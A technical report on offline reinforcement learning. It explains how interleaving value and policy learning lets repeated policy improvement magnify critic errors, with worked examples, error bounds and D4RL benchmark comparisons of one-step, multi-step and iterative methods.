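# Interleaved and decoupled value and policy learning in offline reinforcement learning

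## Learning from a fixed dataset, and two ways to order the learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act. Usually the program learns online, which means it acts, observes what follows, and adjusts. In offline reinforcement learning, it doesn't act while it learns. It has to produce a policy (a rule for choosing actions) using only a fixed set of experience that people or other programs recorded earlier. This has practical uses in fields such as medicine, an example given by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Nobody would let a half-trained policy treat patients, but records of past treatment already exist.

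Most offline methods learn both an estimate of how good each action is and a policy that picks good actions. Some alternate between the two, so that each keeps changing the other. Others learn the value estimates without reference to the policy and then derive the policy from them. This choice determines whether an error in the value estimates can change the policy in a way that makes later estimates worse.

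### States, rewards and values

A robot arm has to put a cube in a drawer. Many times a second, it reads its state s (joint angles, the cube's position, and how far open the drawer is) and issues an action a, a small motion command. The state then changes to s′, and the arm receives a reward r. The reward could be 1 when the cube lands in the drawer, which ends the attempt, and 0 at every other step.

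A Markov decision process is the mathematical form of this set-up. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), a reward function r(s,a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to an assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on anything earlier. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of an attempt is the sum of its rewards, each shrunk by γ for every step of delay, and the aim is a policy with the highest expected return:

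$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

With γ = 0.99, a cube that lands after 50 steps is worth about 0.61 and one that lands after 100 is worth about 0.37, so the arm gets a higher return by finishing sooner.

The state value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s if the arm follows π from there on. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the expected return if the arm first takes action a, whatever π would have done, and follows π afterwards. Their difference, A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s), is the advantage: how much better a is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Action values obey the Bellman equation,

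$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P,\;a'\sim\pi}\big[Q^{\pi}(s',a')\big]$$

so the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever the policy does next. Note the π inside the expectation. An action has no value on its own, only a value given how the arm will behave afterwards.

The offline dataset D is a list of transitions (s, a, r, s′). The behaviour policy, written β, is whatever produced the recorded actions: a human operator, a script, an old controller, or a mixture of these. The simplest thing to do with D is to copy β. Behaviour cloning trains a policy by ordinary supervised learning to give high probability to the recorded actions,

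$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

and it uses neither rewards nor values. Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as the usual baseline for offline methods, and give reasons to expect that one can beat it. Rewards allow a method to pick the good behaviour out of a mixed record. They also allow stitching, the joining of pieces from different recordings: if one log shows the drawer opening and another shows a cube going into a drawer that was already open, a method can in principle assemble the whole task although no log contains it.

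Cloning has its own weakness, unrelated to values. One mistake can bring the arm into a state unlike any in the record, where more mistakes are likely. Levine and colleagues cite a bound on the order of H²ε for the number of mistakes a cloned policy with error rate ε makes over H steps. The bound falls to the order of Hε if the learner can also collect correct actions in the states it reaches itself.

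### Bootstrapping, and the action nobody tried

The critic is a neural network Q(s,a) that estimates action values. One could train it on the discounted rewards that actually followed each recorded action. Most methods bootstrap instead, which means that they train the estimate towards a target containing another estimate:

$$\min_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\Big[\big(r+\gamma\,\bar{Q}(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

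The bar on the second Q marks a target network, a delayed copy of the critic. Without the delay, every update to the critic would immediately shift the target it is trained to fit. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) describes two common ways to update the copy: replacing its weights θ̄ with the critic's weights θ after a fixed number of steps, or moving them slightly towards θ at every step, θ̄ ← ρθ + (1−ρ)θ̄ with a small ρ. Both methods steady the targets but don't correct errors in them.

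As Levine and colleagues point out, the states in the formula all come from the dataset, so the critic never has to evaluate an unfamiliar state during training. But if the next action a′ comes from a learned policy, it can be out-of-distribution, meaning that the dataset supports it weakly or not at all in that state.

Suppose the arm holds the cube just above the open drawer. Every log that reaches this state shows the arm lowering the cube, an action with a true value of about 0.9. No log shows it throwing the cube. The critic still outputs a value for throwing, as it does for any input, but the data doesn't constrain that value. Fujimoto and colleagues call the resulting mistake extrapolation error. The value can be too low or too high, but a policy optimised for high values selects actions whose values are too high. If throwing is really worth 0.1 and the critic outputs 0.95, the policy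 moves towards throwing. The transition leading into this state then gets a target of 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94, the one before it gets about 0.93, and the overestimate spreads to earlier states in the same way.

Online, this mistake tends to correct itself. The arm throws the cube, the cube hits the floor, the failed throw enters the data and the next updates lower the value. Fujimoto and colleagues remark that such optimism can even help online, since it leads the policy to explore where the critic is uncertain. Offline, the arm never makes the throw, so no failure enters the data to lower the 0.95. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2026) bases its case against alternation on this difference, since a better policy gathers new data that correct the critic online but not offline.

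The false value can do harm at deployment, where a policy that follows the critic is enough to make the arm throw the cube. It can also do harm during training by spreading to other states, but only if the critic's targets use the policy's own actions.

### Evaluate, improve, repeat

In actor–critic methods, a second network, the actor, outputs the actions. A program cannot list every continuous motion command and pick the best, so it adjusts the actor's weights by gradient steps that raise Q(s, π(s)). Offline versions usually also keep the actor's outputs close to the recorded actions.

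Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, put most such methods into one template. It starts by cloning the behaviour policy, and the clone serves as π₀. Then, for k = 1 to K:

1. Evaluate: train a critic for the current policy π₍ₖ₋₁₎, using only the dataset.
2. Improve: use that critic to produce a better policy πₖ that stays close to β.

With K = 1, this is a one-step method. It evaluates only β, the policy that produced the data, so the target can use the recorded next action. A multi-step method runs a few rounds and trains both parts to convergence in each. From the second round on, it has to evaluate a policy that did not collect the data, which is called off-policy evaluation. An iterative actor–critic method takes one gradient step on the critic and one on the actor, and repeats this a very large number of times. Brandfonbrener and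 colleagues place most earlier deep offline methods in this last group.

More than one round can help because Q^β is the value of an action if the arm then goes back to behaving as it did in the logs. Suppose the operators often picked up the cube and then did nothing useful with it. Picking it up has a low value under β, even though it would be an excellent move if the right actions followed. A second round can credit the pick-up with the improved behaviour that follows it. When exact tables replace the networks, policy iteration (the textbook name for this loop) produces policies that never get worse from one round to the next and that converge to the optimal one. This guarantee is lost with neural networks and a limited dataset, and how much of the benefit is lost with it remains an open question.

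### Interleaved and decoupled training

*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) sorts offline methods by whether value learning and policy learning are "interleaved" or "decoupled". In a decoupled method, "policy learning does not affect value learning", whereas in an interleaved method the changing policy affects the critic's targets.

The one-step critic is the plainest decoupled case. Its loss, known as SARSA after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, takes both actions from the dataset:

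$$\min_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s',a')\sim D}\Big[\big(r+\gamma\,\bar{Q}(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) is also decoupled, but it learns the value of behaviour better than β's. Its target is r + γV(s′), where expectile regression, an asymmetric regression on recorded actions, pushes V(s′) towards the value of the better actions. A decoupled method therefore need not have K = 1, since IQL's values can build on improved behaviour many steps ahead without any learned policy appearing in the loss.

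| Method | What stands for the next action in the critic's target | Can the learned policy change the critic? |
|---|---|---|
| One-step (SARSA critic) | The recorded next action | No |
| IQL | None; V(s′), fitted on recorded actions | No |
| Multi-step | An action from the previous round's policy | Yes, once per round |
| Iterative actor–critic | An action from the current actor | Yes, at every step |
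| Plain Q-learning | The action with the highest Q(s′,a′) | Yes; the policy is implicit in the maximum |

Plain Q-learning interleaves value and policy learning even though it has no separate actor. Its target takes the maximum over all actions, including untried ones, and this maximum is itself a policy that changes whenever the critic changes. Levine and colleagues also observe that the policy is drawn towards overvalued actions whether it is a separate network or only a maximum. Removing the actor is therefore not enough to decouple a method in the sense that matters for errors.

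A method can be decoupled even if it trains the actor and the critic at the same time. In their version of IQL, Lin and colleagues train both together for a million gradient steps. The code looks like alternation, but the learning is decoupled because the critic's targets do not depend on the actor. If you replaced the actor with random noise halfway through, the critic would come out the same, provided the two networks share no weights. You can use the same test on any method whose description doesn't make clear whether it is decoupled.

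Papers in this literature use these terms differently. Lin and colleagues call a method "coupled" whenever the critic helps to train the actor, so IQL and one-step methods count as coupled. Their "decoupled" methods train the actor by cloning alone and use the critic only to choose among the actor's proposals when the robot acts. This distinction concerns policy extraction, the step that turns a finished critic into a policy. This report uses "interleaved" and "decoupled" as Park and colleagues do.

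### The benchmarks, and a question that experiments can answer

Most of the evidence comes from simulated robots. D4RL, which Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, introduced, pairs each fixed dataset, typically a million steps long, with a simulator for testing the finished policy. Its best-known tasks are about making three simulated bodies run or hop: HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. The name of a dataset tells where its actions came from:

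- "random": an untrained policy.
- "medium": a policy whose online training the researchers stopped early.
- "medium-replay": everything that policy experienced on its way to the medium level.
- "medium-expert": equal parts of expert and weaker data.

AntMaze, also in D4RL, tests stitching with a four-legged robot that must walk through a maze and receives a single reward at the goal. Scores are normalised as 100 × (score − random) / (expert − random), so 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert.

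*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* calls the locomotion tasks in these datasets relatively simple and saturated, and *D5RL* (2024), which introduces a later benchmark, makes a similar complaint about the most widely used datasets in general. A gap of a few points on HalfCheetah is weak evidence about harder tasks. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) introduces a more demanding successor, with 85 datasets across eight types of environment. The policy receives a goal to reach, and the score is the success rate over five test goals per task. The benchmark also includes 410 single-task versions with ordinary rewards. One of its environments, Scene, is close to the running example. In some of its tasks, an arm must unlock a drawer, open it, put a cube inside and close it again, after learning from scripted behaviour that handled the objects at random.

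With a simulator, researchers can do what a hospital could not: run the policy at any point in training and measure how well it performs. They commonly use these measurements to choose settings. Brandfonbrener and colleagues, for instance, tune a small set of hyperparameters this way. A practitioner with only the records cannot see when a policy has peaked, so a method that peaks and then declines is more dangerous in use than its best score suggests.

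With a simulator, researchers can break the central question into three measurements. First, they check whether performance peaks and then falls by saving the policy at intervals, running each copy and plotting its real return. A large fall after an earlier peak in the same run is a performance collapse. Second, they check whether the critic's error rises as the return falls. Brandfonbrener and colleagues measure this error on 1,000 recorded state–action pairs by running the policy three times from each pair and comparing the return it collects with the critic's estimate. Third, they test whether removing the policy's influence on the critic prevents the fall. The cleanest test keeps the dataset and the improvement rule fixed and changes only the number of rounds.

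The third measurement is needed because other faults can produce a similar curve. Over-fitting also makes the curve rise and then fall, but this effect should shrink as the dataset grows. Bootstrapping can carry an error back from one time step to the previous one even if the policy never changes, and this should get worse on longer tasks, including in decoupled methods. In iterative error exploitation, repeated policy improvement optimises against the same uncorrected value errors. Of these three faults, only iterative error exploitation needs a path from the policy back to the critic.

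## How repeated improvement on the same data magnifies value errors

### Failures on fixed buffers

In principle, off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that any policy chose. By 2018, the popular deep versions mostly learned from a buffer of their own experience, which kept growing as they acted. Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG, a standard actor–critic algorithm, on Hopper without ever letting the learner act. In one test, the learner trained on all million steps of another DDPG agent's experience. That agent had added heavy noise to its actions so that the data covered many situations. In another test, the learner trained on a million steps from a trained expert. In the last, two agents learned at the same time from the same growing buffer, but only one of them acted.

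In all three tests, the learner did much worse than the policy that collected its data. The side-by-side test is the most informative, because both agents ran the same algorithm on the same transitions and the gap still appeared in every trial. The agents differed only in their starting weights and in whose mistakes entered the buffer, since only the acting agent could try the actions it overvalued. The acting agent's value estimates stayed stable, while the passive agent's diverged. On the expert data, the learner soon moved to non-expert actions with high estimated values and never learned the task.

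Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) as a remedy. It trains a generative model of the recorded actions, samples candidates from it, lets a small network shift each candidate by at most Φ, and takes the candidate with the highest critic value. BCQ kept its values stable and matched or beat the data-collecting policy in every task. When the researchers raised Φ on expert data, so that actions could move further from the recorded ones, the values became less stable and the return dropped. This supports their diagnosis that out-of-distribution actions cause the problem. BCQ still interleaves value and policy learning, though, because the shifted actions enter the critic's targets. With slightly different settings, some HalfCheetah runs looked stable at 500,000 iterations but became unstable after 750,000 or more.

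The problem also appears with discrete actions, which don't require a separate actor. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) compared existing methods on several Atari games, using data from a single policy per game. These methods did worse than the policy that produced the data, and the best-scoring ones also had stable value estimates.

To test whether more data would help, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, trained SAC, another actor–critic algorithm, on expert HalfCheetah datasets of different sizes. The return improved at first and then fell sharply as training continued, even with larger datasets. The returns were negative, while the critic's values were so large that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale.

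This is weaker evidence against ordinary over-fitting than it looks, because a larger expert dataset mostly adds more expert actions. It hardly constrains the values of actions that experts avoid, which are the values that go wrong. In the same work, an unmodified actor–critic degraded much less on data from a random policy, where every action occurs, so the coverage of the data seems to have mattered more than its size.

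Kumar and colleagues explain the growth of the error with an inequality. Let ζₖ be the critic's total error after k rounds of Q-learning, measured against the optimal values, and let δₖ be the new error that round k adds. Then

$$\zeta_k(s,a)\;\le\;\delta_k(s,a)+\gamma\,\max_{a'}\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big]$$

Each update adds the next state's error, multiplied by γ, to the new error. Because of the maximum, the bound depends on the action with the largest error at the next state. But each round of Q-learning both carries values one time step back and changes the policy implicit in the maximum, so the inequality can't show which of these magnifies the error.

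Kumar and colleagues' method, BEAR, lets the policy use any action with reasonable support in the data, however rare it is compared with the others. They illustrate the reason for this rule with a small gridworld in which the goal is in the bottom-left corner, but the behaviour policy mostly walks to the bottom right. Unrestricted updates carried large errors from rarely visited cells into well-covered ones. Evaluating only the behaviour policy reduced that spread, but gave poor guidance because that policy goes to the wrong corner. Restricting the updates to supported actions worked best. BEAR beat BCQ on medium-quality data, but they report that "performance sometimes still tends to degrade for long learning runs", and they ask for a way to know when to stop.

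### An error that acts as a reward

Brandfonbrener and colleagues isolate the part of the problem that comes from repetition. They start from the fact that a critic trained on limited data never satisfies the Bellman equation exactly. Write ε(s,a) for the amount by which it misses:

$$\hat Q^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\varepsilon(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',\,a'\sim\pi}\big[\hat Q^{\pi}(s',a')\big]$$

This is the ordinary Bellman equation with r + ε in place of r. Its solution is therefore the value of π in a world that pays r + ε. Rewards add up along the policy's path, so the two parts separate:

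$$\hat Q^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\varepsilon(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big]$$

The estimated value equals the true value plus the discounted sum of the errors the policy will encounter. An error of +1 at some action affects the critic exactly as a real reward of 1 there would.

The derivation assumes that ε stays the same whichever policy the critic evaluates. With neural networks this is only roughly true, since the targets change with the policy. Brandfonbrener and colleagues only need the errors to correlate strongly from one round to the next. They expect this because every round uses the same data, so the gaps stay in the same places, and because each round usually starts from the previous round's critic and inherits its mistakes.

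If the reward error ε is fixed, the evaluate-and-improve loop is policy iteration on r + ε instead of the true reward r. With exact tabular evaluation and greedy improvement, each policy is still guaranteed to collect at least as much r + ε as the one before, but it may collect less r. The errors tend to be largest where data are thin, so a policy can often gain more r + ε by favouring actions with large positive errors than by doing the task better. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call this iterative error exploitation.

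A one-step method is less exposed because its critic evaluates β. The sum then contains only errors at states and actions β would visit, and most of these are where the data are dense. Goo and Niekum (2021) make the same point in *You Only Evaluate Once*, where they describe the first critic fit as ordinary on-policy evaluation and say that divergence becomes a risk when the algorithm iterates. But they also found that an unregularised critic for β can depend very little on its action input, so it may give the highest value to a bad action outside the data. They therefore push down the values of unrecorded actions even though they evaluate only once.

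### Two states and two rounds

A small example shows the whole sequence. In state s0, action L ends the attempt with reward 1, and action R leads to state s1 with reward 0. In s1, actions c and d both lead back to s1 with reward 0, so both have a true value of 0, but the critic has an error of +1 on d. The behaviour policy β picks L and R equally often in s0 and picks d only 5% of the time in s1. The discount factor is γ = 0.9. Each improvement step sets the new policy proportional to β(a|s)·exp(Q̂(s,a)/α) with α = 0.5, the same form of update that Brandfonbrener and colleagues use in their gridworld. A larger α keeps the policy closer to β.

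The first evaluation is of β, which appears to earn 0.05 per step forever in s1. This gives s1 an estimated value of 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5. The estimate for R is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, well below the 1 for L. The first improvement step correctly raises the probability of L in s0 from 0.50 to e²/(e² + e^0.9) ≈ 0.75. The true value of s0 also rises from 0.50 to 0.75.

Meanwhile, the same step has changed the policy in s1. There d looks better than c by exactly 1, which multiplies the odds of d by e² ≈ 7.4 and raises its probability from 0.05 to 0.28. This doesn't lower the true value yet, since c and d are equally worthless. But in the second evaluation, the new policy appears to earn 0.28 per step in s1, so s1 looks worth 2.80 and R looks worth 2.52, which is more than L. The second improvement step therefore cuts the probability of L to about 0.05, which lowers the true value of s0.

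| | Under β | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of L in s0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Probability of d in s1 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Critic's estimate for R | 0.45 | 2.52 | 2.52 |
| Critic's estimate for s0 | 0.73 | 1.38 | 2.45 |
| True value of s0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

The loop has converged, because d's lead over c stays at 1 in further rounds. The final estimated value is 2.45, and the true value is 0.05.

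Suppose instead that the true reward for d were 1. The algorithm would compute the same numbers, but its estimates for s0 would equal the true values. The second step would raise the value from 1.38 to 2.45, a gain that a one-step method would miss. Repeated improvement spreads both signal and error, and the algorithm cannot distinguish between them.

Staying closer to β makes the later fall in true value much smaller, but it also reduces the first gain. With α = 1, the true value rises from 0.50 to 0.63 and then falls to 0.47. With α = 2, it rises to only 0.57 and then falls to 0.54. Brandfonbrener and colleagues see a similar pattern in simulated robots, where iterative training will often "begin to learn and then crash" unless the penalty for leaving β is strong.

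### A gridworld that goes either way

Brandfonbrener and colleagues use a 15 × 15 gridworld. Every action in the top-right corner gives a reward of 1, and every action in a cell along the left or bottom wall gives a random reward with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1. The data are 100 trajectories of 100 steps each, from a behaviour policy that mixes 20% optimal with 80% uniformly random behaviour. The learner stores its values in a table and has the exact transition dynamics, so it estimates only the rewards. This setup makes ε the same for every policy, as assumed in the derivation, and rules out neural networks as a cause.

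False rewards in such a grid come from having too few samples of a noisy reward. If the data contain a single reward for some action at a wall, that reward is positive 31% of the time, although the action is bad on average. The average of four recorded rewards is positive 16% of the time, and the average of 25 is positive 0.6% of the time. Because there are many wall cells, a few rarely visited ones are likely to look good by chance. In the run that Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate, the first improved policy has the highest true value, and later rounds move towards these cells. They report only that one step "often" beats several here.

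They then replaced the optimal 20% of the behaviour policy with a policy that always moves down and left, towards the noisy walls. The grid, the rewards, the number of trajectories and α stayed the same, but many rounds now did much better than one. The data contained more visits to the walls, so the reward estimates there became more accurate and left less error to exploit. The behaviour policy also reached the good corner less often, so its value function spread the corner's reward less far across the grid. The one-step method performed worse because it depends on that value function.

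The two grids together are better evidence for the mechanism than either alone. Data from a worse behaviour policy made repeated improvement more useful because it covered the cells where value errors would otherwise have been large. Enough data in the right cells would also fix iterative error exploitation, so a failure that shrinks with more data may not be ordinary over-fitting.

### Distribution shift and maximisation bias

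Two better-known problems also produce bad value estimates offline, and both are easy to confuse with this one.

Distribution shift is the mismatch between the state–action pairs in the data and those the evaluated policy would visit. As a policy moves further from β, fewer recorded transitions are relevant to it, and its estimated value becomes noisier. This would happen even if the learner trained a new critic on fresh data from β in every round.

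Brandfonbrener and colleagues ran nearly that experiment on HalfCheetah-medium. They saved the policy at intervals during an iterative run and, for each saved policy, trained a new critic from scratch on 1,000 new trajectories collected with a clone of the behaviour policy. The squared error of these new critics generally grew as the policy moved away from β, so distribution shift is a real problem in this task. But the new critics did not systematically overestimate values, unlike the critic that had guided the policy's training.

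The fresh critics in that comparison had both new data and new starting weights. The comparison therefore shows that dependence between the rounds matters, but not how much of the bias comes from reusing the data and how much from starting each critic where the last one ended.

Double Q-learning addresses maximisation bias, which a single maximisation is enough to produce. If two actions are both worth 0 and their estimates are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the larger estimate is +1 in three cases out of four, so the maximum averages 0.5 although the true value is 0. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by using one critic to select the action and another to evaluate it, which works to the extent that the two critics' errors differ.

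Critics trained on the same offline data may well make the same errors. If the only recorded visit to a wall cell happened to give a reward of +1, every critic trained on that record will learn +1. Brandfonbrener and colleagues add that an offline learner can exploit the same error more with every round of policy improvement. Earlier results fit this. Kumar and colleagues found that TD3, an unmodified actor–critic, failed on expert data even though it takes the smaller of two critics' values. Fujimoto and colleagues trained a policy to choose actions on which an ensemble of 4 or 10 critics agreed. The values became stable, but the policy still strayed from the expert's actions.

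A policy can also fail without value errors spreading, as in an example from Fujimoto and colleagues. In a world with two states, action a1 gives a reward of 1 in the first state, and everything else gives 0. The data contain only the optimal loop, a1 in the first state and a0 in the second. The critic uses a kernel method, which estimates an action's value from recorded uses of the same action in similar states. Its targets use only recorded actions, and it learns the correct value of both recorded state-action pairs. But each action was recorded in only one state, so the critic gives a1 the same high value in both states. The resulting policy chooses a1 everywhere and doesn't return to the first state to collect the reward again. Decoupled training would not fix this, because the failure occurs when the policy uses the critic's value for an action that was never recorded in that state.

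### What the classical bounds allow

Mathematicians studied errors in policy iteration long before deep learning. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) credits Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1996) with gathering some of the first important results. Suppose that in every round the estimated value of the current policy is wrong by at most δ in any state, and that the improvement step falls short of the best possible one by at most η. The course notes *Approximate dynamic programming* state the classical bound on how far the policies remain from optimal in the long run:

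$$\limsup_{k\to\infty}\;\big\|V^{\pi_k}-V^{*}\big\|_\infty\;\le\;\frac{\eta+2\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The proof in Mansour's (2000) lecture notes shows where the square comes from. In each round, the gap to the optimum shrinks by a factor γ and then grows by a constant, (η + 2γδ)/(1 − γ). The 1/(1 − γ) in that constant comes from time steps, since the policy can lose reward to a slightly wrong choice at every future step. Adding up the constants over all rounds, with older ones shrinking by γ each time, gives the second 1/(1 − γ).

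The constant does not depend on the number of rounds, so if δ stays fixed, even a thousand rounds can do no more damage than the long-run bound permits. But the bound takes the evaluation error δ as given and does not limit how much iterative error exploitation increases it. In the two-state example, the largest error in a state's value is 0.5 when the critic evaluates β and 2.80 one round later.

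The bound is also far too loose to predict a collapse. With δ = 2.80 and γ = 0.9, it allows a loss of at least 504, although the largest possible loss in this problem is 1. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. If ε is the same in every round, greedy policy iteration converges to the best policy for r + ε, and its loss is at most 2·max|ε|/(1 − γ). The classical bound is larger partly because it also covers errors that change from round to round in the worst possible way.

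A version for a finite number of rounds comes closer to the trade-off in the gridworlds. *Approximate Modified Policy Iteration* (2012), whose scheme Brandfonbrener and colleagues adapted for their template, bounds the loss after k rounds by a sum of terms. One reflects how bad the starting point was, and it shrinks like γᵏ. Another multiplies the largest evaluation error so far by

$$\frac{2(\gamma-\gamma^{k})}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

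which for γ = 0.9 grows from 18 at k = 2 towards 180. More rounds remove the handicap of a poor start and increase the exposure to errors. When the behaviour policy is bad and the data cover the state space well, the first effect should win. With good behaviour and narrow data, the second may.

These bounds use the largest error in any state, which limits their practical use, as Munos (2003) points out in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration*. Function approximators usually minimise an average squared error over the data, and this average can be small even when the error is huge in a state that the data rarely contain. Bounds based on averages therefore need an extra factor, the concentrability coefficient, which measures how much more often the learned policies visit a state than it appears in the data. In the version that Kumar and colleagues use, the coefficient equals 1 when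 only the policy that produced the data is allowed, and it can be infinite when a policy reaches states that the data lack. Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári refine this in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* by showing that the loss depends on an expectation of a squared density ratio.

According to *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007), Munos's bounds for policy iteration depend only on the errors of late rounds, so an early mistake fades if later rounds don't repeat it. In offline learning, later rounds can easily repeat the mistake because they use the same data.

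A single round has a different kind of guarantee, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues take from earlier work on conservative policy improvement. A new policy's gain over β is at least its average advantage in the states that β visits, minus a penalty that grows with the policy's distance from β. They know of no similar guarantee for the multi-step and iterative methods. The guarantee gives a reason to trust small steps but doesn't establish how small they must be. The theoretical penalty can be very large, and in practice they replace it with a setting that they tune. The guarantee also refers to the true values of β, while the algorithm has only estimates.

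### When one evaluation is already too hard

Off-policy evaluation, which every method with more than one round needs, can fail without any help from repetition. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that it can require an impossible amount of data even under conditions that sound generous. They describe each state–action pair by d numbers, called features, and assume that the value function of every policy is exactly a weighted sum of these features. They also assume that the data cover all directions of the feature space as evenly as possible. In supervised learning, these two assumptions would be enough to learn accurately from a modest sample. For tasks of H steps, Wang and colleagues construct decision problems in which any algorithm needs on the order of

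$$\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)^{H}$$

samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error. With 20 features and 20 steps, that's 10²⁰ samples.

The construction has d/2 ordinary states at each time step and one special state that the policy under evaluation passes through. The data never include an action taken in the special state, so an algorithm has to infer that state's value from the ordinary states. The features make this value √(d/2) times as large as an ordinary state's. The inference multiplies any estimation error by the same factor, and the enlarged error enters the targets for the previous time step. With d = 20, the error grows about 3.2-fold per step and ten-billion-fold over 20 steps.

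The theorem concerns a single evaluation of a fixed policy, so the errors grow over time steps, not over rounds of policy improvement. Wang and colleagues note that the standard least-squares method remains unbiased here and fails because its variance explodes, so the errors don't tend towards overestimation. The theorem therefore doesn't demonstrate iterative error exploitation or depend on it. It shows that distribution shift can ruin the second round's evaluation before any repeated exploitation begins, and that no better method of fitting the critic can prevent this without stronger assumptions.

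The result describes a worst case, and the data in the main theorem are unlike an ordinary log. Some recorded transitions lead into the special state, but none start there. A log of complete trajectories would normally include the transition that followed. Wang and colleagues prove a second exponential bound for data that a single policy produced, but they have to weaken the assumption about features to get it. They also observe that not every policy can be hard to evaluate from such data, since one can always evaluate the policy that produced the data, as a one-step method does.

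They identify two conditions that limit this error growth. The first, policy completeness, is a stronger requirement on the features. Whenever the estimate at one time step is a weighted sum of features, the correct target for the previous step must be one too. The second is low distribution shift. In their analysis, each time step h contributes a factor C_h ≥ 1 that measures how far the evaluated policy departs from the data at that step, and the error bound contains the product of these factors. The product is 1 if every factor is 1, but exceeds 3,000 if the factor is 1.5 at each of 20 steps. This is a formal reason to keep a policy close to β, and it applies equally to a critic that evaluates a fixed policy and to one in an interleaved loop.

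The lower bound applies to finding good policies as well as evaluating them. Wang and colleagues add an initial choice between a certain reward of 0.5 and entry into the hard problem, whose value is either 0 or 1. Choosing well requires determining which value it has, and that again takes exponentially many samples. This holds however the algorithm orders its value and policy learning, so a decoupled method meant to find near-optimal behaviour faces the same limit. A one-step method avoids the limit because its goal is only to improve on β.

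## One improvement step against many on control benchmarks

Stopping after one round of policy improvement should prevent iterative error exploitation, but it also gives up any gains from later rounds. Brandfonbrener and colleagues measured this trade-off on D4RL by running the one-step, multi-step and iterative versions of their template with the same networks and update rules.

### One update rule, three schedules

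All three versions clone β for 500,000 gradient steps and then fit a critic to it for 2 million. Each then trains a policy for 100,000 steps, and only the critic's schedule differs. The one-step version keeps the critic fixed. The multi-step version splits the policy training into five rounds of 20,000 steps and follows each round with 200,000 critic steps that evaluate the new policy. The iterative version takes two critic steps for every policy step.

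The study covers three ways of improving a policy, each with one setting that controls how far the policy may move from β:

- Best-of-N selection samples N actions from the clone and executes the one with the highest critic value. N ranges from 2 to 100.
- Advantage-weighted regression clones the recorded actions with weights exp(τÂ), where Â is the estimated advantage. τ ranges from 0.1 to 30.
- A behaviour-regularised policy gradient trains an actor to raise the critic's value minus a penalty for leaving β. The penalty's weight α ranges from 0.03 to 10.

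The direct comparison of the three schedules uses the policy gradient, whose objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\hat Q(s,a)\big]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\hat\beta(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

Here β̂ is the clone, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In this direction, known as reverse KL, the penalty is large when the policy assigns high probability to actions that are very unlikely under the clone. The policy can drop some of β's actions with little penalty.

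For each method and dataset, the researchers tried six values of the setting on three random seeds, ran the resulting policies in the simulator, and kept the value that performed best. They then used that value to train on seven more seeds. The scores below are means and standard errors over all 10 seeds, with 100 evaluation episodes per seed.

| Dataset | One-step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
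| HalfCheetah-medium | 55.6 ± 0.2 | 40.8 ± 8.6 | 47.4 ± 3.5 |
| Walker2d-medium | 85.6 ± 0.4 | 75.9 ± 0.5 | 75.4 ± 0.8 |
| Hopper-medium | 83.3 ± 1.4 | 53.0 ± 1.0 | 54.2 ± 0.6 |
| HalfCheetah-medium-expert | 93.5 ± 0.1 | 93.6 ± 0.3 | 93.6 ± 0.2 |
| Walker2d-medium-expert | 110.9 ± 0.1 | 76.3 ± 15.9 | 108.2 ± 0.3 |
| Hopper-medium-expert | 102.1 ± 1.3 | 101.3 ± 3.9 | 82.7 ± 7.4 |
| HalfCheetah-random | 6.9 ± 1.0 | 13.7 ± 1.7 | 16.3 ± 1.6 |
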